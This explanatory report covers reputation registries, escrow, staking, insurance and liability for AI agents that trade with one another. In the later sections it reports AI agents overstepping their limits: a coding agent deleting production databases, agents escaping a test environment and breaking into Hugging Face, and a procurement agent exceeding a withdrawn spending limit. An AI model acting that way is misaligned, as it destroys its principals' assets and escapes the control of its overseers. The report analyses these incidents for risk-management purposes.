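Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service, and the rest were mostly placeholders. A listing also doesn't prove that the service works. Owners who left the description empty seldom added one after the first day. Only 0.9 per cent of agents had both a fairly complete registration and signs of later activity by their owners, though a working agent may not need its entry updated. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little evidence of working agents.

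On Ethereum, 1 per cent of accounts owned 58.5 per cent of the agents, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a few operators ran them. On Base, for example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to different accounts. Ownership on BNB Smart Chain was much more evenly spread, but that doesn't prove that the owners were independent. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes registries inflated by a few accounts with dozens of agents each from those inflated by many disposable accounts with one agent each. A limit on agents per account would stop only the first practice.

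Ratings were even more concentrated. The 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote an average of 387 ratings each. Twenty of them, whose first money came from the same account, wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of the total. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

These campaigns did not always raise scores. Nearly three-quarters of the ratings from the group of twenty were exactly 70. When the researchers removed suspicious ratings, scores on Ethereum typically fell by 11 points among agents that still had other ratings, but scores on BNB Smart Chain rose by 9. The repeated values look more like automated filling of the registry than simple promotion. The researchers did not test whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

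Few reviewers on Base appear to have been customers. Only 6.2 per cent had ever sent the type of payment that agents there use to buy services, even counting payments to agents they hadn't rated. Some ratings were explicit endorsements, including 957 on Base labelled "miner-vouch". All had the same positive value, and the registry required no stake behind them.

An agent's rating on one blockchain is also a poor predictor of its rating on another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. A purchasing agent that checks only one registry could therefore miss a bad record in another.

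### The price of a reputation

The registry's standard summary is an average. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with a single rating of

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The contract would have accepted a single rating of about −155,000, which would have reduced that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would make such attacks harder, but still cheap. An attacker who wanted to raise an average to τ would then need

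*n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 could reach 90 with ten more perfect ratings. At the typical fee on Base, they would cost less than 3 cents.

The median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90. The median cost of a rating, and therefore of this manipulation, was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received about $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the manipulation there. This figure excludes payments that the researchers couldn't match to one agent.

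A relying party, such as a purchasing agent, can ask the registry to average only the ratings of reviewers the agent selects. This works if the agent already knows which reviewers to trust. If it has never dealt with any of them, it still needs someone to vouch for them.

### What a stake for reviewers would change

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a standard test for whether an agent is active, and fixed scales so that a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't averaged with one of 86 out of 100. It also recommends replacing the ordinary average with a median or trimmed mean, limiting each reviewer's influence, and linking ratings to payments or completed tasks. Reviewers funded from the same source would share one limit, because a limit per account is useless when accounts cost almost nothing to create.

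The researchers also propose that influence should cost more when more is at stake. A reviewer could post a bond and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. Suppose a false rating earns the reviewer 70 cents and the chance of catching it is 0.4. By the earlier condition *dL* ≥ *b*, the bond would have to be at least 1.75 dollars.

Honest reviewers usually earn nothing. If an adjudicator wrongly confiscated 5 per cent of their bonds, each rating would cost the reviewer about 9 cents on average, more than 30 times the present fee on Base. Many would stop reviewing, while people with something to gain from a rating might continue. Slashable bonds suit paid sponsors better than volunteer reviewers because a sponsor can charge a fee to cover this risk.

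The study also suggests giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. This needs no adjudicator, but a cleaner's owner could pay the cleaner from a second account and get the money back. The researchers did not implement or test any of these changes.

### Escrow with one evaluator

ERC-8004 doesn't handle payments. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed companion standard for holding a payment until someone approves the work. The retailer's purchasing agent would put the cleaner's $40 fee in escrow and name an evaluator, which could be the purchasing agent itself. Once the cleaner submits its work, only the evaluator can accept it, which releases the fee to the cleaner, or reject it, which returns the fee to the purchasing agent. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

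This escrow differs from a bond because the client puts up the money. A cleaner that does bad work can lose its fee but nothing else. If it sells the customer list for 60 dollars and submits a well-cleaned file, it keeps both the 60 dollars and the fee. The standard also makes rejection and expiry final, with "no dispute resolution or arbitration", and gives the client no way to reclaim the fee if the theft is discovered after the job is completed.

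The evaluator doesn't have to post a stake, although Crapis and colleagues suggest staking or reputation checks for high-value jobs. In their sample code, an evaluator can receive a fee for accepting work but not for rejecting it. An evaluator with no stake and little reputation therefore has a reason to accept bad work even if nobody bribes it. Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove this bias.

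*ERC-8183* is still a draft. A participant in its discussion welcomed what they believed was the standard's first production deployment. There is better evidence that a related system, the Agent Commerce Protocol, is in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* traced 669 ratings on Base to payments, and 668 of those payments went into that system's escrow. The study does not report how often the escrow refunded a client.

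Another proposal in the *ERC-8183* discussion would add a bond, which the basic standard lacks. Agents would lock up collateral for each job, and valid claims would be paid from it. The contract would reserve the collateral when the agent accepts the job, so two clients could not rely on the same money.

### AgentVouch

AgentVouch applies staked endorsement to "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that agents install. The rules are in its *On-Chain Reputation Oracle for AI Agents*. A skill's author can post a bond, and sponsors can stake USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, behind the author. If a complaint about a paid skill succeeds, the author's bond is used first, and the sponsors' stakes cover what remains. An authorised resolver can also set up a refund pool, from which buyers can reclaim up to the price they paid. In earlier documentation, AgentVouch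 also promised that people who successfully challenged a bad author could earn money.

A complaint about a free skill puts only the author's bond at risk, even though any sponsor's stake also appears in the author's record. A relying party that looks only at the total staked could therefore overestimate its protection.

Sponsors share 40 per cent of the income from a paid skill, which gives them a reason to look for good authors. But a popular skill can earn a sponsor too much for its stake to be a deterrent. The 25-dollar stake in the first example could deter a sponsor from accepting up to 10 dollars. A sole sponsor of a 1-dollar skill earns 40 cents per sale, so it reaches that amount after 25 sales. The stake would therefore have to grow with sales.

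The reputation score has a similar weakness. It rises by 10 points for each dollar staked on an author and falls by 1,000 points for each complaint that the resolver upholds. An author could offset an upheld complaint by adding 100 dollars to its own bond. AgentVouch shows upheld complaints separately and warns users not to rely on the score alone.

AgentVouch runs on a test network, where users stake test tokens. Its repository lists vouching, bonds and disputes as built, while stronger governance for a main-network launch and chains of trust between sponsors remain to be built. An AgentVouch essay describes the mechanism as early and slashing as something that should happen "in the long run". The disputes in the project's instructions are sample records that illustrate the data format. None of these sources documents a sponsor losing real money.

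### Vouch and the Agency Protocol

*Economic Trust Staking as an Access Control Mechanism* (Carroll, 2026) describes Vouch, a system from the company Percival Labs. Its first application is controlling access to AI models. A customer would post a stake and find sponsors to stake money on its conduct, and customers with more sponsors would get more access. This is meant to stop people from opening thousands of accounts to copy a model's capabilities.

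Carroll estimates that an attacker with 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 separate trusted sponsors, which assumes that each sponsor backs only one account. If each could back ten, the attacker would need 2,400. The rules forbid circular endorsements, but that ban doesn't prevent one owner from arranging its own accounts in a chain.

After a report of misuse, three investigators would examine anonymous evidence separately. A randomly selected jury would then decide, and slashing would require a 75 per cent majority. The slashed money would go partly to the model provider that reported the misuse and partly to a community fund, and the system would destroy the rest. If a customer doesn't pay for completed work, a separate rule sends the customer's forfeited stake to the fund, and the worker receives no compensation.

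Several protections for the accused also reduce deterrence. No single decision can take more than half of a stake, so a sponsor that needs to risk 25 dollars must post 50. Carroll says elsewhere that sponsors can lose up to 100 per cent, which conflicts with that limit. A first offence brings only a warning and a lower score. If that rule applied to each account separately, an attacker that committed only one offence per account would never lose money.

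According to Percival Labs' *Vouch* website, the scoring software is live and a first agent has registered. The site lists staking payments as under construction and documents no disputes or slashings. Its claim that cooperation pays better than misconduct is therefore untested.

The third design, *Agency Protocol* (Joseph, 2025), has agents stake money on their own promises. Each promise requires a refundable deposit and a non-refundable fee. Other agents assess whether the agent kept its promise, and those with better records in the relevant field have more influence. Their collective assessment determines whether the agent gets its deposit back. The published abstract doesn't specify who receives a confiscated deposit.

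Agents with good records would post smaller deposits. This would lower costs for reliable agents but may remove the deposit where it is most needed. In an earlier example from *Tempting the Agent*, only agents with a lot of business needed a stake to stay honest. Joseph claims to prove that honesty is stable for some parameter values and that cheating becomes increasingly expensive for groups of more than eight. These results are theoretical, and the proposal includes an implementation plan but no records of use.

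### A dispute over a badly cleaned file

Suppose the retailer sends the cleaner 10,000 customer records and agrees to pay 40 dollars. A sponsor posts a 25-dollar bond, which the retailer will receive if more than 2 per cent of the cleaned records contain errors. The cleaner returns the file on time, but the retailer complains that it is full of mistakes.

Some complaints would be easy to settle. Software can check when the file arrived, whether every postcode has the right format, and whether any two records are identical. Protocol violations on blockchains are often just as easy to verify. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the signatures prove the violation, and nobody needs to judge the quality of its work.

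This complaint is harder. The file contains a J. Smith and a John Smith at the same address. They may be one customer or a father and son, and the file alone may not show which. The retailer may also have damaged the file after receiving it. Recording a digital fingerprint of the file on delivery would rule that out, but it wouldn't show which records are wrong.

An adjudicator could check a random sample of 100 records by hand and confiscate the bond if it finds at least four errors. A cleaner with an acceptable error rate of exactly 2 per cent would fail this test 14 per cent of the time, and one with an error rate of 5 per cent would pass 26 per cent of the time. Checking 500 records and allowing up to 16 errors would reduce both mistakes to about 3 per cent. But at 20 seconds a record, the check would take nearly three hours, which is a lot of work for a 40-dollar job.

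The sponsor may also object that one bad file doesn't make its endorsement false, because it said the cleaner was competent, and competent cleaners sometimes fail. To avoid this argument, the bond should depend on the result of the job rather than on the sponsor's opinion. AgentVouch gives examples of both kinds of claim. An adjudicator can test whether a skill "installs successfully" far more easily than whether it "works as described".

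### Running the job again

A validator could clean the original file again and compare the results. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) allowed one trusted agent, a committee or a service with a stake to do this check. Rerunning works well when a task has one correct answer, but data cleaning often requires judgement, so two good cleaners may return different files.

Suppose the file has 200 doubtful pairs of records, and both cleaners decide 95 per cent of them correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 19 pairs, though they are equally accurate. A difference between their files is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not enough to justify slashing. If the cleaners use the same model, they may instead make the same mistakes and agree.

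The cleaner can also influence the result. In the Ethereum Improvement Proposals specification, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, so a dishonest cleaner could choose one that it owns or has bribed. The request includes the finished work as well as the original input, so a lazy validator could approve the file without rerunning anything. The retailer should choose the validator or have the system select one at random. It should also occasionally submit work with known faults to see whether the validator notices.

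### Juries and named evaluators

A jury can consider evidence that a rerun would miss, such as whether the retailer's instructions were clear. Its reliability depends on how many jurors must agree and whether they make the same mistakes. The table assumes that each person or agent checking the work reaches the right verdict 80 per cent of the time.

| Who decides | Bad work punished | Good work punished | Bribes needed to escape punishment |
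|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 20% | 1 |
| Three independent validators, majority vote | 90% | 10% | 2 |
| Twelve independent jurors, nine votes to punish | 79% | less than 0.01% | 4 |
| Twelve jurors that always agree | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The nine-vote rule protects honest cleaners and sponsors very well, but lets about a fifth of bad work go unpunished. That advantage disappears if the jurors always agree, as copies of one model might.

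Four bribed jurors can prevent slashing even if the other eight vote for it. Random selection makes it harder to know whom to bribe, but helps less if one owner controls many possible jurors. An owner with a fifth of a large pool would have four or more seats on about 21 per cent of juries. Under Carroll's rules, jurors vote in secret and reveal their votes later. This stops them from copying one another, but an owner can still pay for a vote after seeing it.

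A named evaluator is usually quicker and cheaper than a jury, and the retailer and cleaner can choose one that understands customer data. But a dishonest owner has only one evaluator to bribe, and that evaluator's error rate applies to every case it handles. An owner who stands to lose a 150-dollar bond could offer nearly 150 dollars for a favourable verdict, far more than the normal fee for evaluating a 40-dollar job.

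In the *ERC-8183* (2026) discussion, one contributor proposes making evaluators stake money and wait before taking cases, with partly random selection so that clients can't pick a friendly one. Another participant reported in April that an evaluator had staked 100 tokens on a test network. Someone would still have to decide when an evaluator was wrong. A second evaluator could do this but would need supervision too, so these reviews have to end with a verdict that the parties accept or evidence that software can check.

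Combining several models doesn't remove the need for judgement. In one trial described in the *ERC-8183* discussion, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek checked a job. Two approved it, and the third rejected it for lack of evidence. The system rejected the job because its rules required more agreement. A simple majority rule would have accepted it, so the choice of threshold determined who got the money.

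### Making poor work easier to prove

CryptoSlate reports that no method of verifying results has become standard for commerce between agents. For now, the parties can reduce disputes by basing stakes on conditions that software can test. Carroll recommends separating jobs with such conditions from those that need human-style judgement. In ETHGlobal's *AgentCred*, a hackathon prototype, a program running in secure hardware checks a staked agent's output against fixed rules. The hardware can protect the program from tampering, but it cannot correct a badly chosen rule. For example, if the only rule is that no duplicates may remain, an agent cleaning a customer list can satisfy it by deleting half the customers.

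Planted records would give the retailer a better test. Before sending the file, it could add 50 pairs of realistic duplicates and record a fingerprint of the list of pairs. After the cleaner returned the file, the retailer would reveal the list, and software would count how many pairs the cleaner missed. The fingerprint would prove that the retailer didn't change the list after seeing the result.

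Suppose the sponsor loses its bond if the cleaner misses seven or more planted pairs. A good cleaner that finds 95 per cent of duplicates would fail about 1 per cent of the time, while a poor one that finds 80 per cent would fail about 90 per cent of the time. This test is more accurate than checking 100 records by hand and requires no jury. It works only if the planted pairs resemble the real duplicates and the cleaner can't tell which pairs were planted. The file should also contain similar pairs that the cleaner must leave separate.

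The retailer could also add an invented customer with a unique email address to the list. If advertising arrived at that address, the retailer would know that someone had leaked the list. But if it had given the same file to validators or jurors to settle an earlier dispute, any recipient could be responsible. The retailer would need to give each recipient a copy with a different invented customer to know whose bond to claim.

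## Developers and insurers standing behind deployed agents

A retailer that can prove who leaked its customer list still needs someone who can pay. The firm that developed or deployed the cleaner is an obvious candidate, because it can change how the cleaner works and a court can order it to pay damages. The firm could post a bond or promise payment in other ways, and these arrangements differ in who bears the loss.

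### Four ways to promise payment

With a posted bond, the developer puts up its own money. With a surety bond, another company, the surety, promises to pay the retailer if the developer doesn't. The developer agrees in advance to repay the surety, so the surety lends its credit rather than taking over the loss. A warranty is the developer's promise that the cleaner will meet a stated standard, and an indemnity is its promise to cover a customer's losses from a named cause. With liability insurance, the developer pays a premium, and the insurer pays claims for which the developer is legally responsible.

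| Instrument | Who pays the retailer | When | Who bears the loss in the end | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted bond | Whoever holds the deposit | After a proven failure, from money already set aside | The developer | The deposit |
| Surety bond | The surety | After a valid claim | The developer, unless it cannot repay | The amount of the bond |
| Warranty or indemnity | The developer | After a valid claim | The developer | The cap in the contract, and whatever the developer owns |
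| Liability insurance | The insurer | Once the developer's liability is clear | The insurer, apart from the deductible and any rise in premiums | The policy limit |

A developer's warranty protects the retailer only up to the amount the developer can pay when the retailer makes a claim. An insurer is more likely to have the money, but its policy may exclude the loss.

Some products combine these features. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018, which Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes as a performance warranty. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below a defined threshold. Software companies also offer indemnities. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites one that Microsoft introduced in 2023, which covers copyright claims over the software's output and so would not help a retailer with a badly cleaned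 file.

Carroll (2026), in *Economic Bonds and Cryptographic Identity as Digital Institutions for AI Agent Governance*, borrows another device from the construction industry. The customer holds back 10 per cent of the price for a period after completion, in case defects appear. On the cleaner's 40-dollar fee that is 4 dollars, which might cover correcting a few records but not the 80 dollars that a stolen list costs the retailer.

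### What insurance does to the incentive

A bond encourages a developer to be careful because the developer loses the money if the cleaner fails. Insurance moves that loss to a company that does not control the cleaner. Suppose the cleaner works for 1,000 retailers and has a 5 per cent chance each year of a fault that would cost each of them 80 dollars, or 80,000 dollars in total. Monitoring would cost the developer 1,000 dollars a year and reduce the chance to 2 per cent. This would lower the average annual loss by 2,400 dollars (3 per cent of 80,000 dollars), so the monitoring is worthwhile. The table shows how much of that saving reaches the developer.

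| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer from monitoring |
|---|---|
| The developer bears the whole loss | $2,400 |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | $0 |
| Insurance with a $20,000 deductible at a fixed premium | $600 |
| The same deductible, with a premium that reflects the monitoring | $2,400 |

With full insurance at a fixed premium, the developer has no financial reason to monitor. If the policy has a deductible, the part of a claim that the developer pays itself, preventing a claim saves the developer some money. At a fixed premium, the deductible has to be at least 33,300 dollars for monitoring to pay for itself. Raising the premium after a claim has a similar effect. With a 20,000-dollar deductible, a claim would have to add at least 13,300 dollars to later premiums for monitoring to pay for itself.

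A premium based on the developer's precautions can restore the whole saving before anything goes wrong. To set one, the insurer needs audits to find out whether the monitoring takes place. A surety needs audits less, because the developer has to repay whatever the surety pays out. The developer therefore still has a reason to be careful, as long as it can afford to repay.

Some insurers already inspect agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a technical standard, insurance, and audits that test whether an agent can be made to leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reports that its prices reflect how safe the agent is. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests models for vulnerabilities before covering them and avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications. Both companies are coverholders,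 which issue policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. Those insurers carry the risk, so they pay most of the claims when a coverholder misjudges an agent.

A yearly questionnaire is a poor substitute for an audit. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that policyholders often answer such questions incorrectly and that agents change within months. They propose that underwriters ask about specific safeguards, such as the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. Under this rule, a data-cleaning agent that reads strangers' comments in a private customer file could not communicate externally.

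Other proposals would base the price on the agent itself. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses an agent's observed behaviour, where it is deployed and how exposed its customers are to estimate losses. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes charging more for systems with greater agency in sensitive fields unless they have safety mechanisms.

Evidence from older industries on whether insurers can judge and reduce new risks is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that early insurers of nuclear power estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. In cyber insurance, competition for customers made it hard for underwriters to insist on basic controls such as multi-factor authentication, and premiums rose abruptly after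 ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if more companies bought insurance for AI agents.

### Who is responsible in the first place

A liability insurer pays only if the developer is liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats who pays and who is responsible as separate questions. It warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability depends on conduct, such as whether the firm verified the limits on its agent.

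*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers two ways of making someone accountable for an agent's actions. One is to hold the human principal liable for all of them. Hadfield and Koh object, in a passage Carroll quotes, that few legal systems make people liable for actions they could not foresee. The other is to let the agent hold assets in its own name, which a court or a similar digital institution could seize.

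Carroll presents Vouch, his company's staking system, as a way to do the second. Forfeiture has an advantage over a negligence claim because it requires only proof that the failure happened, not that anyone foresaw it. But the stake in Vouch is a budget that the agent is authorised to use for its operations. If the agent can spend the money, or its owner can withdraw it, before a claim succeeds, the stake protects the retailer less than a deposit would.

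Any such system has to identify whom it is penalising. Chan and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield, call for agent identities that others can verify, that link to a legal entity, and that resist duplication. According to Carroll, they consider existing methods inadequate. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare several sources of trust between agents and conclude that none is enough alone. They would require both cryptographic proof and a stake for high-impact actions, with reputation as a supplement. For the cleaner, proof could show which program ran, a bond could cover theft of the list, and past customers could describe the quality of the work.

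Reid and colleagues focus more on preventing losses. To stop unauthorised deals between organisations, they suggest having humans approve large purchases, having both agents confirm the terms, and adding a cooling-off period. Where no shared rules exist, they advise firms to limit how much their agents can risk with unknown counterparties. These controls would be useful even with a bond, which may cover only part of a loss, but they slow transactions.

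The objection about foreseeability may be weakening. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have now been published, a deployer knows or ought to know that such harm can happen. A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of its case.

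The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, even without negligence, for defects that cause certain kinds of harm. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so the retailer, as a business, would have to rely mainly on its contract with the firm behind the cleaner or on a negligence claim.

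### What insurers offered in 2026

Most insurance coverage for agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents came from older policies that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own, and American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms.

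Erin Kenneally warns that a business can therefore lose cover without noticing (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company aims to supply underwriters with data on AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Cyber insurers have moved the other way, and leading ones now state that they cover security failures caused by AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Insurers also tend to write cyber policies on the assumption that somebody broke in. In April 2026, a coding agent used valid credentials to delete PocketOS Software's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Because there was no intruder, the loss may not have counted as an insured event. The retailer could face the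 same difficulty, since it gave the cleaner its customer list. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording.

Dedicated policies are meant to cover such cases. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to 25 million dollars in cover per organisation, including for autonomous agents. It also sells this cover together with a policy from the insurer Chaucer that has a 10-million-dollar cyber limit, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage as reinsurers struggle*. The two companies agree in advance that Chaucer's policy covers breaches and outages, while Armilla's covers faulty output or an agent's actions where no cyber event has occurred, as Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* explains.

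The highest limit Trout and colleagues found for a dedicated policy was $50 million, which they consider 10 to 100 times too small for the largest deployments. The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, available from January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy is designed for agents that exceed their authority, skip a required approval or expose data. It may also pay for misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges.

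A common exclusion could leave the cleaner's developer without cover for losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, which usually comes from another company. Trout and colleagues support this exclusion for now, because a single fault could otherwise produce claims from thousands of policyholders. But the exclusion removes cover for the kind of fault most likely to reach all the cleaner's customers at once.

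The exclusion is also hard to apply. Without detailed logs, an error in the model may be impossible to distinguish from a mistake in how the developer configured it. The developer and the retailer may have a similar dispute. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely one, in which a business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business set up the agent badly.

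### When one agent hires another

Suppose the cleaner hires a second agent to check addresses, and that agent hires a third to look up postcodes. The postcode agent leaks the customer list, which costs the retailer 80 dollars. The retailer has a contract only with the cleaning firm.

If the cleaning firm is fully liable, it pays the 80 dollars and tries to recover the money from the address firm, which then tries to recover it from the postcode firm. The retailer has to find and sue only one company. If each firm is liable for a share instead, say 20 per cent for the cleaning firm, 30 for the address firm and 50 for the postcode firm, the retailer has three separate claims of 16, 24 and 40 dollars. If the postcode firm has disappeared, the retailer recovers only the 40 dollars owed by the other two. Under full liability, the cleaning firm or the address firm would bear that loss. This seems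 fairer, since they chose to pass the work on and could have asked for a bond.

Fixed shares can also discourage the firm best placed to prevent the leak from doing so. Suppose the postcode firm could spend 3 dollars to reduce the chance of a leak by 5 percentage points. This would reduce the total loss by 4 dollars on average, so it is worth doing. But if the firm pays for only half the loss, it saves only 2 dollars and won't spend the 3. If the other firms can recover the whole loss from it, it saves the full 4 dollars and takes the precaution.

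That recovery depends on evidence. Reid and colleagues describe how responsibility becomes hard to trace when organisations keep separate records that nobody can combine. They recommend that each participant sign a record of its own agents' actions and that all participants share a tamper-evident log and a common identity system. A signature doesn't prove the action took place, but it stops the signer from changing its account later.

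Suppose each firm can prove its claim against the next one 80 per cent of the time. Of the 80-dollar loss, the cleaning firm then bears 16 dollars on average, the address firm 12.80 and the postcode firm 51.20. The first sponsor's full liability is now split according to the quality of the records rather than who was at fault. The postcode firm's precaution costs 3 dollars but now saves it only 2.56, so the firm no longer takes it. The precaution would be worth taking only if each claim succeeded at least about 87 per cent of the time.

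The retailer still does better with full liability, because the firms in the chain are better placed to keep these records and to choose each other. The European directive likewise lets individuals claim the full amount from any business liable for the damage. The cleaning firm can protect itself by forbidding further delegation, or by allowing it only when the next firm gives the same guarantee and signs its records.

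Full liability needs an exception for the retailer's own mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then reduces the limit to 10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit with a seller that did nothing wrong. In a longer chain, several agents could be acting on permission that the principal has already withdrawn, and no sponsor should have to pay for the resulting deals unless it had a duty to check that the permission still held.

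### Losses larger than the sponsor can pay

A firm cannot forfeit more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example has no insurance and only 30,000 dollars in assets. A fault that costs its customers 80,000 dollars would bankrupt it and leave them at least 50,000 dollars short. Monitoring would save this developer 3 per cent of 30,000 dollars, or 900 dollars, which is less than the 1,000-dollar cost, so it doesn't monitor, although a richer developer would.

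Insurance can strengthen the developer's incentive to monitor its agent. An insurer that covered the whole 80,000 dollars and charged according to risk would reduce the premium by 2,400 dollars if the developer monitored the agent. But the developer would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because it loses an average of 1,500 dollars a year without insurance or monitoring, while monitoring and a premium that just covered the expected claims would cost it 2,600. Customers or the law would have to require the insurance. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* suggests that regulators set a minimum.

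Software is prone to faults that reach many customers, because every copy of an agent shares the same code. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They cite a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer data and affected every agent on the platform. They also note that security researchers found most known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale. Model suppliers limit the danger by running different families of models, and most application developers keep a backup with another supplier.

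Many agents can go wrong together, as happened in July 2026, when agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. If each agent had an independent 2 per cent chance of taking part, the expected number would be about 24. The agents shared software but were also in contact with one another, so the figure of 700 doesn't show how much the shared software contributed.

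The cause of the failures makes little difference to how much a sponsor owes. A sponsor that had promised 100 dollars for each agent that misbehaved, and had reserved 2,400 dollars for the expected 24 failures, would have owed 70,000 dollars at once.

The incident caused no reported damage, according to Reuters, but it raises the question of whose insurance would have paid. Stewarts, a British law firm, writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a victim's cyber policy may well pay out, because typical wording covers unauthorised access by anyone or anything. The agents' operator is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy may cover attacks on others only if the facts count as a "system failure", and its professional liability policy generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator.

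Shared faults are a problem for insurers too. Suppose an insurer covers 100 developers, each with a 2 per cent chance of an 80,000-dollar loss in a year. It expects to pay 160,000 dollars a year. If the failures are independent, 480,000 dollars covers the claims in 99.6 per cent of years. If all the developers use the same model and fail together, the average is unchanged, but claims total 8 million dollars in one year out of fifty. The insurer then needs about 17 times as much money on hand, which its customers pay for through their premiums. Infosecurity Magazine cites an Aon executive who said the industry could absorb a single 400-million-dollar loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI supplier's error.

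Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage, with some strain, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones they suggest a fund owned jointly by AI developers, bonds that pass catastrophe losses to investors, and government support. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making the developer alone liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. Victims would know whom to claim from, and insurers would know the most they could owe. But the developer would have no further financial reason to prevent harm above the limit, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

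### Whether large bonds would exclude small developers

In the earlier example of a sponsor and a cleaner with the same owner, it took a 150-dollar bond to deter the theft of a 60-dollar customer list. A developer with 30,000 dollars available could post that bond for 200 jobs at a time. A company with 30 million dollars could post it for 200,000, even if its software was worse. The company could probably also raise the money more cheaply, which would lower the continuing cost of keeping capital locked up. Large bonds would therefore favour established companies. Part of that advantage is deserved, since a company with more money can pay for more of the harm it causes.

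A surety might charge the small developer 3 per cent a year, so backing 1,000 jobs at once would cost 4,500 dollars a year instead of requiring a deposit of 150,000 dollars. But the surety expects the developer to repay any claims it pays, so it may refuse a firm with only 30,000 dollars or ask for collateral. An insurer doesn't expect repayment but may require an audit. An audit that costs 10,000 dollars a year would add 10 dollars to each job for a developer with 1,000 jobs a year, but 100 dollars for one with 100 jobs, which is more than the 40-dollar fee for the job.

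Cheaper monitoring would help insurers offer smaller policies. Trout and colleagues report that partnerships with cloud companies have allowed cyber insurers to write such policies profitably, and they expect that data from model suppliers could make this possible for agents too. Small developers could also form a mutual fund to share losses, although it would offer little protection if they all relied on the same model.

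The retailer can reduce the bond by giving each developer less to steal. It could split the customer file by postcode, which keeps most duplicates together, and send a tenth to each of ten small developers. If each part is worth 6 dollars to a thief, a 15-dollar bond is enough for each job, provided the developers are independent.
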